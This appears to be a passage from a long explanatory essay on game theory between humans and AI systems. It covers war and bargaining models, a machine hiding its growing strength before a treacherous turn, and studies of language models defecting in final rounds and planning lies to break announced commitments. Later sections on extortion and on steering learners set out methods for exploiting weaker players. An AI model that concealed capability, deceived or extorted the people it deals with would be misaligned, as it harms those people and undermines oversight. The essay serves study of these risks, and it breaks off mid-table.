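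War can also break out when both sides agree about their chances but can't trust each other to keep a bargain. Suppose there are two periods with a pot of 1 in each, and the winner of a war in the first period takes what is left of both pots. The humans have a 90% chance of winning now but only 10% later. If war destroys a fifth of both pots, fighting now is worth 1.44 to the humans and 0.16 to the machine. An agreement that gave the humans 1.5 over the two periods and the machine 0.5 would be better for both.

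In the second period, the machine could expect 0.72 from fighting, so it would leave the humans at most 0.28. Even if it gave them the whole first pot, they would end up with only 1.28, so they attack in the first period. If their chance of winning had fallen only to 50%, peace could have been worth up to 1.6 to them, and they could have accepted it. Sudden jumps in ability are therefore more dangerous than gradual growth, and Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI systems improve.

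Some bargains make this problem worse because they change which side is stronger. A machine that accepts an off-switch weakens its position in every later dispute, and humans who let it improve itself weaken theirs. Any compromise on these questions is unstable, since the side that gains power can use that power to demand more.

Once fighting starts, both sides may want to limit it. Human armies rely on symmetries to do this. For example, each side has a reason to spare the other's cities if it has cities of its own to lose. But AI systems may have no cities or civilians, or may run in data centres inside human cities. Goldstein suggests giving them a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that a conflict could have a recognisable border.

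His analysis applies to AI systems of roughly human ability. He compares situations where one side is far stronger to people stepping on ant-hills, because the stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting. The model therefore describes the period before a treacherous turn, when humans might still win. In the model, a machine would want to hide its growth during that period, because humans who realised how strong it was about to become would have a reason to attack it even if it had no plan to betray them.

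### Small trades under law

Salib and Goldstein look for an agreement that could survive these problems. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which humans and a machine each choose whether to attack the other. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and its victim gets nothing. Each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. A contract not to attack would be useless, because a breach would leave no working court and perhaps nobody to sue. A human promise not to delete the machine or change its goals would also be hard to believe, since humans would gain by breaking it.

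One proposal is to give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue. An AI system might then invent a vaccine in exchange for computing power, and the sale would be small enough for an ordinary court to enforce. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 trades both have earned more than the 5,000 they could have seized by attacking. Unlike a promise of restraint, each trade benefits both sides, so neither has to sacrifice anything to keep the arrangement going.

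The figure of 1,667 depends on the model's assumption that an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, however much it earned from trade beforehand. A machine that could keep its earlier earnings would compare the 5,000 only with what it could earn from the remaining trades. If it expected trade to end eventually, it would attack as soon as fewer than 1,667 trades were left, however much it had already gained from trade.

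The model also leaves out discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would generally only increase the number of trades needed. But at a discount factor of 0.999 per trade, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, so no number of trades would be enough. The factor has to be at least 0.9994. If the two sides trade once a day, a machine needs to value next year at only about 80% of this one, which isn't demanding, but if they trade once a year, it needs to value next year at 99.94% of this one. Legal rights could therefore make peace much easier to sustain if they led to frequent and valuable trade.

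Even then, each side has to expect the other to trade. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 in total to each side, trading is the better choice only if the other side is at least 50% likely to trade too. If it is worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein think the law could help by giving humans a public way to show that they mean to cooperate.

Salib and Goldstein expect these incentives to last until a machine is very powerful. Until then, it might lose a war, or win one but find that the humans had destroyed what it wanted. It might also gain from leaving some work to humans, for the reasons Thompson gives. But Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would make no difference to a machine that faced no such risk and had nothing to gain from trade. A machine might also spend its earnings on reaching that point sooner. They suggest making its rights conditional on not using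 its wealth to become more dangerous, which works only while somebody can take those rights away.

### Observers and deals with AI systems

A machine that no longer feared humans might still care how others would react to a broken promise. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) lists the presence of observers among the things AI systems could make their commitments depend on, although its model leaves out reputation. Like the chain store's later challengers, observers matter only if the stronger player wants something from them and they expect it to treat them as it treated others. The colonial powers evidently did not expect to lose much by betraying people whom other Europeans also saw as outsiders. Other superintelligences might not react to a broken promise either, since they would have little need to judge the machine by how it had treated humans if they could read its code.

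*A high-level model of AI bargaining* is mainly about AI systems bargaining with each other, but some of its examples could apply to deals with people. An AI system might be paid for its labour, or for a commitment not to sabotage work on alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals that people intend. Interpretability tools, which examine what happens inside a model, might let people verify such commitments. If the tools worked on a system that was trying to defeat them, humans would know more about the system they were dealing with, but they would still need to know what it would do after it became more powerful.

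A deal avoids that problem if the machine does its part first, while humans can still check the work and respond to a breach. The machine then has to trust the humans to pay. *If Anyone Builds It* rejects any deal that a machine would have to keep after becoming superintelligent, but holds that people should honour the promises they make to AI systems now. In 2024, some users promised ChatGPT $2,000 with no intention of paying, because this sometimes produced more thorough answers. A system that knew about such promises would have good reason to ask for payment in advance, as Leeson's villagers did.

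## Language models told when the game will end

A language model that knows which round is last can defect in that round without facing retaliation, so its choice there gives some evidence of why it cooperated earlier. Several research groups have run this test since 2025, mostly with the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

### Five models and their strategies

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B. The models' training data covers the published literature on the prisoner's dilemma, and the prompt avoided that literature's usual terms. It described an interaction with "another agent" over several rounds, labelled the two options L and R, and asked for a single letter with no explanation.

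Pal and colleagues asked each model what it would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, whereas most earlier studies let models play and recorded what happened. Each model answered each of these five questions 50 times, and the table shows how many times it chose to cooperate.

| Model | First round | After both cooperated | After only the model cooperated | After only the other player cooperated | After both defected |
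|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 |

Each row describes a complete strategy for a player who remembers only the previous round, so Pal and colleagues could calculate how any opponent would fare against it. In an endless game, all five strategies were equilibria that sustained cooperation between two copies of the same model. When each round had a 1% chance of being the last, only GPT-4o's and Llama's strategies were still equilibria.

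Such a small change can matter because Claude forgives so readily. A player who always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in the second, when Claude retaliates. Claude then cooperates again and the cycle repeats, so the defector averages 3. Steady cooperation also earns an average of 3, so in an endless game the defector gains nothing. But if the game may stop at any time, the defector averages about 3.01, because each 5 comes before the 1. GPT-5's answers have the same weakness. GPT-4o plays grim trigger, so it never forgives a defection. Against Llama, a constant defector would average only about 2.7.

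A hundredth of a point matters little, but Claude gave exactly the same answers when the chance of the game ending was 50%, where constant defection against it would average 3.67. Gemini and GPT-5 became less cooperative as the chance rose, in line with theory. Pal and colleagues recount an earlier experiment in which GPT-4, an older model, reacted much more strongly, defecting in every round once the prompt mentioned even a very small chance of ending.

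Claude's strategy still came first in 12 of the 15 tournaments that Pal and colleagues ran among the five models' strategies, under various payoffs and chances of the game ending. None of the other four strategies was aimed at exploiting its forgiveness, though a player that studied Claude's habits first could have done so.

### Exactly ten rounds

Pal and colleagues then had the models play each other and copies of themselves, which made 15 pairings. When the prompt described a game of "at least 10 rounds", every model cooperated in every round. When it described a game of exactly 10 rounds, four of the models still cooperated throughout. GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth against every opponent.

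Against the other models, GPT-5 finished with 32 points and its partner with 27. Full cooperation would have given each 30. When GPT-5 played a copy of itself, both defected at the end and finished with 28. Under backward induction, GPT-5 would have defected from the start, but that would have been a mistake against these partners. A player who defects in all ten rounds against grim trigger gets only 14 points.

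The other models missed an easy gain, since defecting in the last round is better whatever the other player does. At least three of them could apply that reasoning in a game with a single round and no further interaction, where Claude and GPT-4o defected in all 50 trials and Gemini in 42. Llama cooperated in all 50. The last of ten rounds presents the same choice, but the prompt also listed nine rounds of mutual cooperation, and the models may have continued the pattern. They also had to work out from the round number that no more rounds would follow.

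Adding one sentence to the prompt could reverse a model's behaviour. With "Exploit the other agent as much as possible", all five models switched to constant defection, apart from some cooperative first moves by GPT-5 and Llama. Constant defection is a crude way to exploit anyone who retaliates. Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini also defected almost all the time when told to maximise their own points, although the original prompt already described their total points as their reward. "Be a saint" made every model except Llama cooperate unconditionally. A model's behaviour under neutral wording is therefore poor evidence of how it would behave for an operator who wanted it to take advantage of people.

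### Newer models in the last round

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in ten-round games, including several models newer than those in the first test. The 25 models fell into three groups.

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost always in round one and 57% of the time in round ten. People playing games of known length typically cooperate in only 10 to 20% of final rounds. Gemini 3 Pro started at 87%, stayed above 54% through round nine, and dropped to zero in round ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro also never cooperated in the last round. GPT-5 Nano, a small model, cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round.

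Affonso compares Gemini's pattern to the reputation-building that Kreps and colleagues described in 1982, and the models' written reasoning fits this comparison. The Gemini 3 models often mentioned trust and reputation through round nine, then used words such as "strategic" and "defect" in round ten. The Claude models kept mentioning fairness and mutual benefit. Affonso suggests that they may value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that they may just not be inclined to apply backward induction here. Some opponents were programs that always defect, so part of the decline in Claude's cooperation could be retaliation.

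Responding to a known ending seems to require some level of capability. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that most of the smaller models it tested behaved the same way whether or not the game had a known end. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, cooperated more when the game might go on indefinitely, but its choices did not depend on which round it was in. It had apparently learned that people cooperate less in games with a fixed end, but not the reason they do.

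However, a model's ability doesn't determine how it uses this knowledge. Affonso found that the company that made a model predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did. But a company's earlier models are a weak guide to how its next one will behave. Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated to the end in Pal and colleagues' games, while its successor never did in Affonso's. Among OpenAI's small models, overall cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but it was 48% for the larger GPT-5.4.

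The wording of the prompt also matters. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played 15 rounds without knowing how many there would be, and average cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% to the end. The first version of the study treated this as a departure from backward induction. This was later corrected, because backward induction doesn't predict defection when players don't know when the game ends.

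These games differ greatly from the case of a far more capable agent. The players were near equals, they had no use for the points, and the prompt included when the game would end. A machine that was outgrowing the people it dealt with would have to judge for itself when they could no longer punish it, and it would have something real to gain. Ten-round games test whether a model recognises an ending and acts on it, and Gemini 3 Pro did both. A treacherous turn would require the same skill, but also a reason to want what the machine could gain by betrayal.

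### What models write about the future

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments, most of them between two language models and ten standard strategies such as tit for tat and grim trigger. They asked the models to explain each move before making it. The prompt gave the history of play and the chance that the match would end after each round. After each phase of a tournament, strategies that had scored above average gained copies and the others lost them. The tournaments produced almost 32,000 moves with written reasons.

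Three of the tournaments used the same pair of models and differed only in how soon matches were likely to end.

| Chance of ending after each round | Equivalent discount factor | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

Once the discount factor fell below grim trigger's threshold of one half, Gemini cooperated only 2% of the time, whereas GPT-4o mini cooperated 96% of the time, more than ever. Gemini grew from two copies to 16 in a population of 24, and GPT-4o mini had died out by the third of five phases. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so the exact populations could easily have been different, but the gap in cooperation rates is too large to be due to chance.

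Two other language models then classified a tenth of the explanations. Google's models mentioned how long the game might last in 94% of theirs, and OpenAI's in 76%. Both discussed the opponent in about three quarters. In one explanation, GPT-4o mini noted the 75% chance that the match would stop but wrongly concluded that it should cooperate, because this "could foster trust" if the game continued.

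Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that the written reasoning shaped the decisions, and some of their figures support this. When the chance of ending was 25%, Gemini cooperated in 62.5% of the sampled moves whose explanations mentioned the ending, and in 82% of the others. But a model already inclined to defect might have mentioned the ending to justify its choice, and the comparison can't distinguish that from reasoning that shaped the decision.

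*SODE* (2026) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, often calculated the value of a single round and defected when cooperation would have brought a higher payoff. A prompt that stressed the long run kept one such model cooperating steadily with a generous partner. Against an extortionate partner, reasoning models mostly ended up in mutual defection. Models trained only to follow instructions reacted less, and some passively went along with the extortion.

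### Planned lies

A player that means to defect can also lie about it beforehand. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick play ten rounds in groups of five. In each round, every model wrote a private plan, announced to the others what it would do, and then acted. Afterwards it saw everyone's actions and payoffs and rated how much it trusted each of the others. They ran 20 trials of each of 126 combinations of game and group, using six games.

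In the game where lying did the most harm, five diners split a restaurant bill equally. Each does better by ordering the expensive meal whatever the others order, but they get 3 each if all order the cheap meal and only 2 each if all order the expensive one. Groups of only GPT-5.2 broke 97% of their announcements in this game, and in more than 90% of cases the model had already described the lie in its private plan. No model was consistently honest or dishonest across all the games. GPT-5.2 broke only 15% of its announcements in a game where everyone's reward depended on the least effort anyone made, and Claude's rate ranged from zero in that game to 62% in another.

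Shi and colleagues warn that a private plan is also text the model produced, and may not reflect what led to the action. Breaking an announcement was not always selfish. Groups of Llama models, for example, usually announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, earning almost the full 3 each.

Payoffs were much less equal in mixed groups. One Llama among four GPT models averaged 0.82 a round, while the GPT models averaged 2.37. Among four Claude models, Llama averaged 0.02 and the Claude models 2.62. Llama tended to act on the others' promises, ordering the cheap meal when they said they would, and the others then ordered the expensive one. Llama did worse when it spoke last, because it received more promises before choosing. It could see after each round that the others had broken their promises, yet the gap lasted for all ten rounds.

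Claude and GPT did not exploit each other. In the first round, both promised the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one about 90% of the time. By the fourth round, they had learned to announce the expensive meal truthfully but not to cooperate, and they still earned only 2 each.

### Stronger models against weaker ones

The Llama results may reflect a habit of trusting others more than a lack of ability. Bargaining experiments compare models of different ability more directly. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations in which a buyer who knew more about demand bargained with a seller over quantity and price. In negotiations between the weakest models, 19% of agreements left one side with a loss, compared with none for the most capable models.

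Ability predicted less reliably which side got the larger share. When Liang and Xu replaced a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5 mini, against the same GPT-5.2 seller, the buyer's share of the gains fell only from 37.9% to 35.2%. Alibaba's most capable Qwen model did worst as a seller against other companies' best models, keeping 27%. The discount factors that the prompts assigned to the two sides mattered far more, accounting for 90% of the variation in shares that the design could explain.

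Pairings were more lopsided in *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025), where models made each other repeated offers over how to divide a sum. Stronger models consistently took more from weaker ones. The widest gap the paper highlights was between Gemini 2.5 Pro, which made the proposals, and the much smaller GPT-4.1 mini.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the weaker side included people with real belongings to trade. For a week, AI agents bought and sold items for 69 of the company's employees, who could not step in once trading began. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

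For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was only $12. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

The people represented by Haiku, the weaker agent, mostly didn't notice their disadvantage. On a seven-point scale with 4 as the fair midpoint, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, while deals by Opus were rated 4.05. Participants saw their results from all four markets before they answered the survey. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. Tastes differ and second-hand goods have no obvious correct price, so a person could lose a few dollars on every deal without any single deal looking wrong. A weaker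 player who can't tell they are losing has no reason to retaliate or leave.

In Project Deal, an agent bargained for each person. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), 216 people bargained for themselves, but only with one another. The models played the same games separately, so the study couldn't test whether people and models would exploit each other.

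A stronger player could also profit by learning a weaker one's habits. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) measured this in one-off games of matching pennies, where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. The safe strategy is to choose at random with the right probabilities, as with the jewel hidden in one of two boxes. The experimenter used half of a model's replies to choose the opponent's best move and the other half to score that move. The opponent earned 24% more than its equilibrium payoff against GPT-6 Luna and 26% more against Claude Haiku 5.5, both small models released more recently than any of those in the ten-round games. When the models could use a randomising tool, the opponent's advantage over these two almost disappeared.

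## Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

The experimenter in those matching-pennies games profited by predicting a model's next move, but in the repeated prisoner's dilemma a stronger player can take most of the gains without predicting anything. It follows a simple fixed rule under which the weaker player does best by always cooperating, while it cooperates much less itself. The stronger player takes more when the weaker player cooperates more. Press and Dyson (2012) showed how to construct such a strategy in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. Until then, theorists had generally assumed that no simple strategy could enforce an unfair split.

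### A fixed relation between the scores

The strategy of a player who remembers only the previous round consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round. The second column of the table gives these probabilities for Press and Dyson's example, which uses the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

| Previous round | Extorter's chance of cooperating next | Average change in its cooperation | Extorter's gain above 1, minus three times the other player's |
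|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | −4 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −13 |
| Only the other player cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | +7 |
| Neither cooperated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third column, cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0. After a round of mutual cooperation, the extorter's figure falls from 1 to an average of 11/13, a change of −2/13, or −4/26. Over a long game these changes must average out to zero, whatever the other player does, because the figure always stays between 0 and 1.

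The last column gives the extorter's gain minus three times the other player's, with each gain measured from the 1 that a player gets from mutual defection. If only the extorter cooperates, it gets 0, which is 1 less, while the other player gets 5, which is 4 more. Subtracting three times 4 from −1 gives −13. Every entry in this column is 26 times the one to its left, so this column must also average zero in the long run. The extorter's average gain is therefore exactly three times the other player's. Press and Dyson proved this with determinants, so they call such rules zero-determinant strategies.

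The weaker player can't change the ratio, but it does determine how much there is to divide. If it always defects, the extorter soon stops cooperating and both get 1. If it always cooperates, let x be the share of rounds in which the extorter cooperates. The extorter cooperates again after 11/13 of those rounds and after 7/26 of the others, so

x = (11/13)x + (7/26)(1 − x),

which gives x = 7/11. The weaker player gets 3 in those rounds and 0 in the rest, an average of 21/11, or about 1.91. The extorter gets 3 in those rounds and 5 in the rest, an average of 41/11, or about 3.73. Their gains above 1 are 10/11 and 30/11.

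Raising the ratio further brings the extorter smaller and smaller gains. At five to one, the best scores are 3.94 for the extorter and 1.59 for the other player, and at ten to one they are 4.13 and 1.31. The extorter's average approaches 4.33 but never reaches it, as with the lopsided patterns that the folk theorem allows. At a ratio of one to one, the family of strategies includes tit for tat.

A longer memory would not help the weaker player. Press and Dyson proved that against an opponent who remembers only the last round, any strategy based on a longer history produces the same scores as some strategy based on the last round alone. The stronger player can extort while remembering only that round, as long as it knows the rule and can stick to it.

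A player can also fix the other's score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives cooperation probabilities of 3/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which hold the other player's average at 2 whatever that player does. No player can fix its own score this way. By slowly varying the other's score between 1 and 3, a stronger player could reward any habit it wanted to encourage. If both players know the method, each can hold the other at 3, and then neither gains by defecting.

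### Giving in and holding out

Suppose the weaker player cooperates at random in a quarter of rounds and then experiments with cooperating more. Against the three-to-one extorter, its average score rises from 1.28 to 1.52 when it cooperates half the time, and to 1.91 when it always cooperates. If it keeps any change that raises its own score, it will end up cooperating fully, and the extorter's average will rise from 1.83 to 3.73. Press and Dyson simulated players that adapted in small steps like this, and all of them reached full cooperation, although there is no proof that such players always would.

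A weaker player that understood the rule could refuse to cooperate, hoping the stronger one would offer better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Compared with giving in, refusing lowers the weaker player's payoff by 0.91 a round and the extorter's by 2.73. But refusing is pointless if the stronger player has "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, and left its strategy fixed.

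How long each side should hold out depends on its patience. Suppose both get 1 a round until one gives way, and both have a discount factor of 0.99. The weaker player gains by refusing if the stronger one will switch to fair cooperation within 78 rounds. The stronger player gains by insisting only if the weaker one will give way within 30, because extortion would bring it only 0.73 a round more than the 3 it would get from fair cooperation. With a discount factor of 0.999, it could wait about 310 rounds and still gain. A stronger player that lost less from mutual defection could wait even longer.

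Giving in is also risky for the weaker player. Once it always cooperates, the stronger player could earn more, 5 per round, by always defecting. The two strategies are therefore not a Nash equilibrium, and the weaker player gets its 1.91 only while the stronger one keeps to its rule.

Some strategies make extortion backfire. Tit for tat keeps the two players' long-run scores equal, and the only equal scores that fit a three-to-one ratio of gains are 1 and 1. Two extorters playing each other also get 1 each. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) describes strategies that make an extorter lose more when it tries to impose a larger ratio.

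Generous strategies, which belong to the same family as extortion, can have this effect. A player who uses one accepts the larger share of any shortfall below the score of 3 from mutual cooperation. If the weaker player's shortfall is always twice the stronger player's, the relations between the scores determine how much the extorter earns at each ratio.

| Ratio the stronger player imposes | Stronger player's average | Weaker player's average |
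|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | 2.11 | 1.22 |
| 3 to 1 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| 2 to 1 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 1 to 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

A stronger player that adjusted its ratio to raise its own score would end up at one to one. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023) likewise finds that unbending players can make a fair offer serve an extorter's own interest. But while the extorter holds out at three to one, the weaker player gets 1.40 when it could get 1.91 by giving in, a temptation that is easier to resist for a player that cannot adapt at all.

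### People against programmed extorters

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, tested whether people give in to extortion. Sixty first-year biology students in Germany each played 60 rounds against one of four computer programs, with each point worth ten cents. Nobody told them how long the game would last or that they were playing a program. Two programs were extorters, designed to gain either 3 or 1.5 times as much above 1 as the student did. The other two were generous, designed to fall short of 3 by either 3 or 1.5 times as much as the student did. Against all four, the students would have earned most by cooperating in every round.

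The extorters outscored every student they faced but did worse than the generous programs. The extorters averaged 1.92 and 2.08 points a round, while the generous programs averaged 2.35 and 2.37. Students cooperated with the extorters in 34% of rounds and with the generous programs in 68%. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extorter never cooperated, compared with one of the 30 facing a generous program. Cooperating 10% less lowered the stronger extorter's score by 0.29 points a round and the student's own score by 0.11.

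Hilbe and colleagues think the students were punishing unfairness, and more than half of the students reported afterwards that equality had influenced their choices. But the extorters' strategy may also have been harder to learn. The extorters defected in the first round and never cooperated after mutual defection, so a student had to cooperate alone and get nothing before discovering that cooperating would earn more. The generous programs cooperated from the start and never defected after mutual cooperation.

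In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) gave people more time to learn. They tested the stricter extorter and the more generous program from the German experiment on 256 students in China. Half the students played about 60 rounds and half about 500. Within each half, some knew they were playing a computer program and others knew only that their opponent was fixed. The table shows which program scored more.

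| | About 60 rounds | About 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Students not told about the program | Generous | Generous |
| Students told about the program | No clear difference | Extorter, by 2.94 to 2.26 |

In the long games where students knew about the program, their cooperation with the extorter rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. In the last 60 rounds the extorter averaged 3.13, more than mutual cooperation would have given. The fixed relation between the players' scores implies that its opponents averaged about 1.65 over the whole game, while those who faced the generous program averaged about 2.75. Among students who didn't know about the program, cooperation with the extorter fell over the 500 rounds, so longer play alone was not enough to raise cooperation.

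Telling the students about the program may have changed their behaviour because they didn't mind unfairness from a machine, or because they realised that a fixed program would never offer better terms. The experiment can't separate these explanations. If the second is right, a far more capable machine might face more resistance than the simple program did, because it could revise its terms.

Even people who know exactly how a program plays often respond badly. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, 100 students and 149 online workers each played 24 games against a program they knew was using grim trigger. They had passed a quiz on the rules, and the screen showed the program's next move before each choice. As in the original dilemma, cooperation was worthwhile only if the chance of another round was at least one half.

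The participants were right to cooperate more when another round was more likely. When the chance of another round was 10%, a tenth of the students cooperated in the first round, and when it was 70%, about three quarters did. But only two students and one online worker made the best choice every time. More than half of each group cooperated at least once after defecting, which could only lose them points. Many people also cooperated for a while and then defected in a round they seem to have guessed would be the last. They did this more often as they gained experience, even though the chance of another round never changed during a game.

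Some refusals in the extortion experiments may therefore have been mistakes rather than protests, since the programs used there were much harder to understand than grim trigger. A stronger player facing people like these can't assume that the right incentives will produce the behavior it wants, and if it never forgives, it loses a useful partner over a single error.

### When extortion beats generosity

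An extorter always earns more than a generous player if the weaker player cooperates equally often with both. The table applies to the two programs in Wang and colleagues' experiment, on the assumption that the weaker player cooperates at random with a given frequency.

| How often the weaker player cooperates | Extorter's average | Generous player's average |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 0.69 |
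| 25% | 1.83 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 2.56 | 2.06 |
| 75% | 3.20 | 2.59 |
| Always | 3.73 | 3.00 |

Generosity therefore earns more than extortion only if it brings enough extra cooperation. A generous player that gets full cooperation earns 3, and an extorter earns the same if the weaker player cooperates about two thirds of the time. The generous programs in Germany got 68% cooperation. An extorter would need about 46% to earn as much, but the extorters there got only 34%. In the long games in China where students knew about the program, the extorter got 68% and the generous program 65%, so the extorter earned much more. Real people respond to what the other player has just done, so these thresholds are only approximate, but they fit both experiments.

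Weaker players are more likely to cooperate with an extorter who can easily replace them. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* studied groups of people in which one member could have a partner replaced. Of the 29 people with this power, 13 became extorters, cooperating in 37% of rounds while their partners cooperated in 59%. The extorters earned 27.1 cents on average and their partners 16.1, whereas both sides earned 22.1 when the powerful player did not extort. The powerful players chose whether to extort, so those who did may have had more compliant partners to begin with. Still, partners who could be replaced had more to lose by refusing than the students in Germany did.

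Without such an advantage, extortion between people tends to fail. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people try to get more than mutual cooperation would give them. They succeeded only in games where extortion could be part of a Nash equilibrium, and in the other games their attempts destroyed cooperation.

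A player may extort even when this lowers its earnings from the game, if it has another reason to outscore its partner. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, some players could win a €10 bonus in addition to their game earnings. Those who extorted earned less from the game than generous players did, and made up the difference only through the bonus. Their partners punished them by defecting, but the extortionists did not become more cooperative. A stronger player that cared about its lead over its partner as well as its own total would be just as hard to discipline.

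### Steering a player whose learning rule is known

An extorter keeps to one rule and waits for the weaker player to adapt. If the stronger player knows how the weaker one learns, it can instead vary its play over time to steer that learning. Research on this mostly concerns no-regret learners, which over a long game do almost as well as if they had played the best single action in every round against the same moves by the other player. Many common learning rules achieve this by nearly always choosing the action that would have earned the most in total so far.

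*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) shows how a seller can exploit a buyer who learns in this way. In its example, the item is worth 0.25 to the buyer in half the rounds, 0.50 in a quarter and 1 in the remaining quarter. A seller who charges the same price every round can earn at most 0.25 a round, or 150 over 600 rounds. The seller could instead give the item away for the first 300 rounds and then charge 1.

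The buyer keeps a separate record of how well buying has turned out at each value. When the item is worth 0.50, buying gains 0.50 in each free round and loses 0.50 in each expensive one, so the record stays positive until the end and the buyer keeps buying. When the item is worth 0.25, each expensive round loses three times what a free one gained, so the record reaches zero after about 100 expensive rounds and the buyer stops buying at that value. When the item is worth 1, the buyer always buys.

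The seller therefore sells an item in each of the first 100 expensive rounds and in half of the last 200, earning 200 in total. The buyer's net benefit is 75, compared with 150 at a steady price of 0.25. With a more elaborate series of offers, the seller can take nearly all of the 300 that the items are worth to the buyer.

Braverman and colleagues point out that a buyer paying 1 for something worth 0.50 can't know whether the high price is permanent or a passing anomaly, so it isn't obvious that the buyer should stop. They also designed a better learner, which checks whether it would have gained more by behaving as it does when the item is worth less. The buyer who values the item at 0.50 would then copy the one who values it at 0.25 and has already stopped buying. Against this learner, the seller can do no better than charge the best fixed price.

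Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, extended the analysis to other games and proved that, under mild assumptions, a stronger player can earn about as much against any no-regret learner as it could by publicly committing itself to the best available strategy. It can sometimes earn more against learners that favor the action with the best total payoff so far. In one of the paper's games, the stronger player would earn 0 by committing, but it can earn an average of about 1 a round by steering the learner. It spends the first half of the game giving one of the learner's three actions a terrible record. In the second half that action would be the learner's best reply, but the learner avoids it because of its record, and the stronger player collects 2 a round.

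The stronger player can't get more than the value of commitment if the learner has only two actions. The same holds if the learner also checks, for each action, whether a different one would have done better in the rounds when it used that action.

In the prisoner's dilemma, committing to either action or a fixed mixture of the two is worth only 1, so a stronger player can't extort a no-regret learner. The learner treats the other player's past moves as given. Defecting would have scored more against any fixed list of moves, so it learns to defect and both players get 1. Press and Dyson's adapting player, by contrast, gives in because it tries each strategy for long enough to see how the extorter responds. Extortion therefore works best on a player that can learn that its cooperation will be returned but doesn't realise that refusing might bring better terms.

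In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), a language model agent trained to influence how another language model agent learned outscored that opponent in every game tested, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma. An ordinary agent given a summary of the earlier play did not gain the same advantage.

Finding the best way to steer a learner may be beyond even a very capable player. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) studied players that know both sides' payoffs and exactly how the learner updates. They proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can get within a certain fixed amount per round of the best possible result in every game. If P did equal NP, a huge class of seemingly intractable problems could be solved quickly. The proof gives weaker players little protection, because it concerns the hardest games and near-perfect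 results, and simple strategies can still gain a lot. The seller in Braverman and colleagues' example raised its income by a third with a single price change.

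## When the weaker player gains from being simple

Braverman and colleagues' seller earned more because the buyer's habits were predictable, but predictable habits can also help a weaker player. A stronger player that knows what its opponent will do will choose the reply that is best for itself, so the weaker player can choose a habit for which that reply is also good for the weaker player.

### Chicken against an opponent with foresight

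In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or drive straight. The table again lists the stronger player's payoff first.

| | Weaker player swerves | Weaker player drives straight |
|---|---|---|
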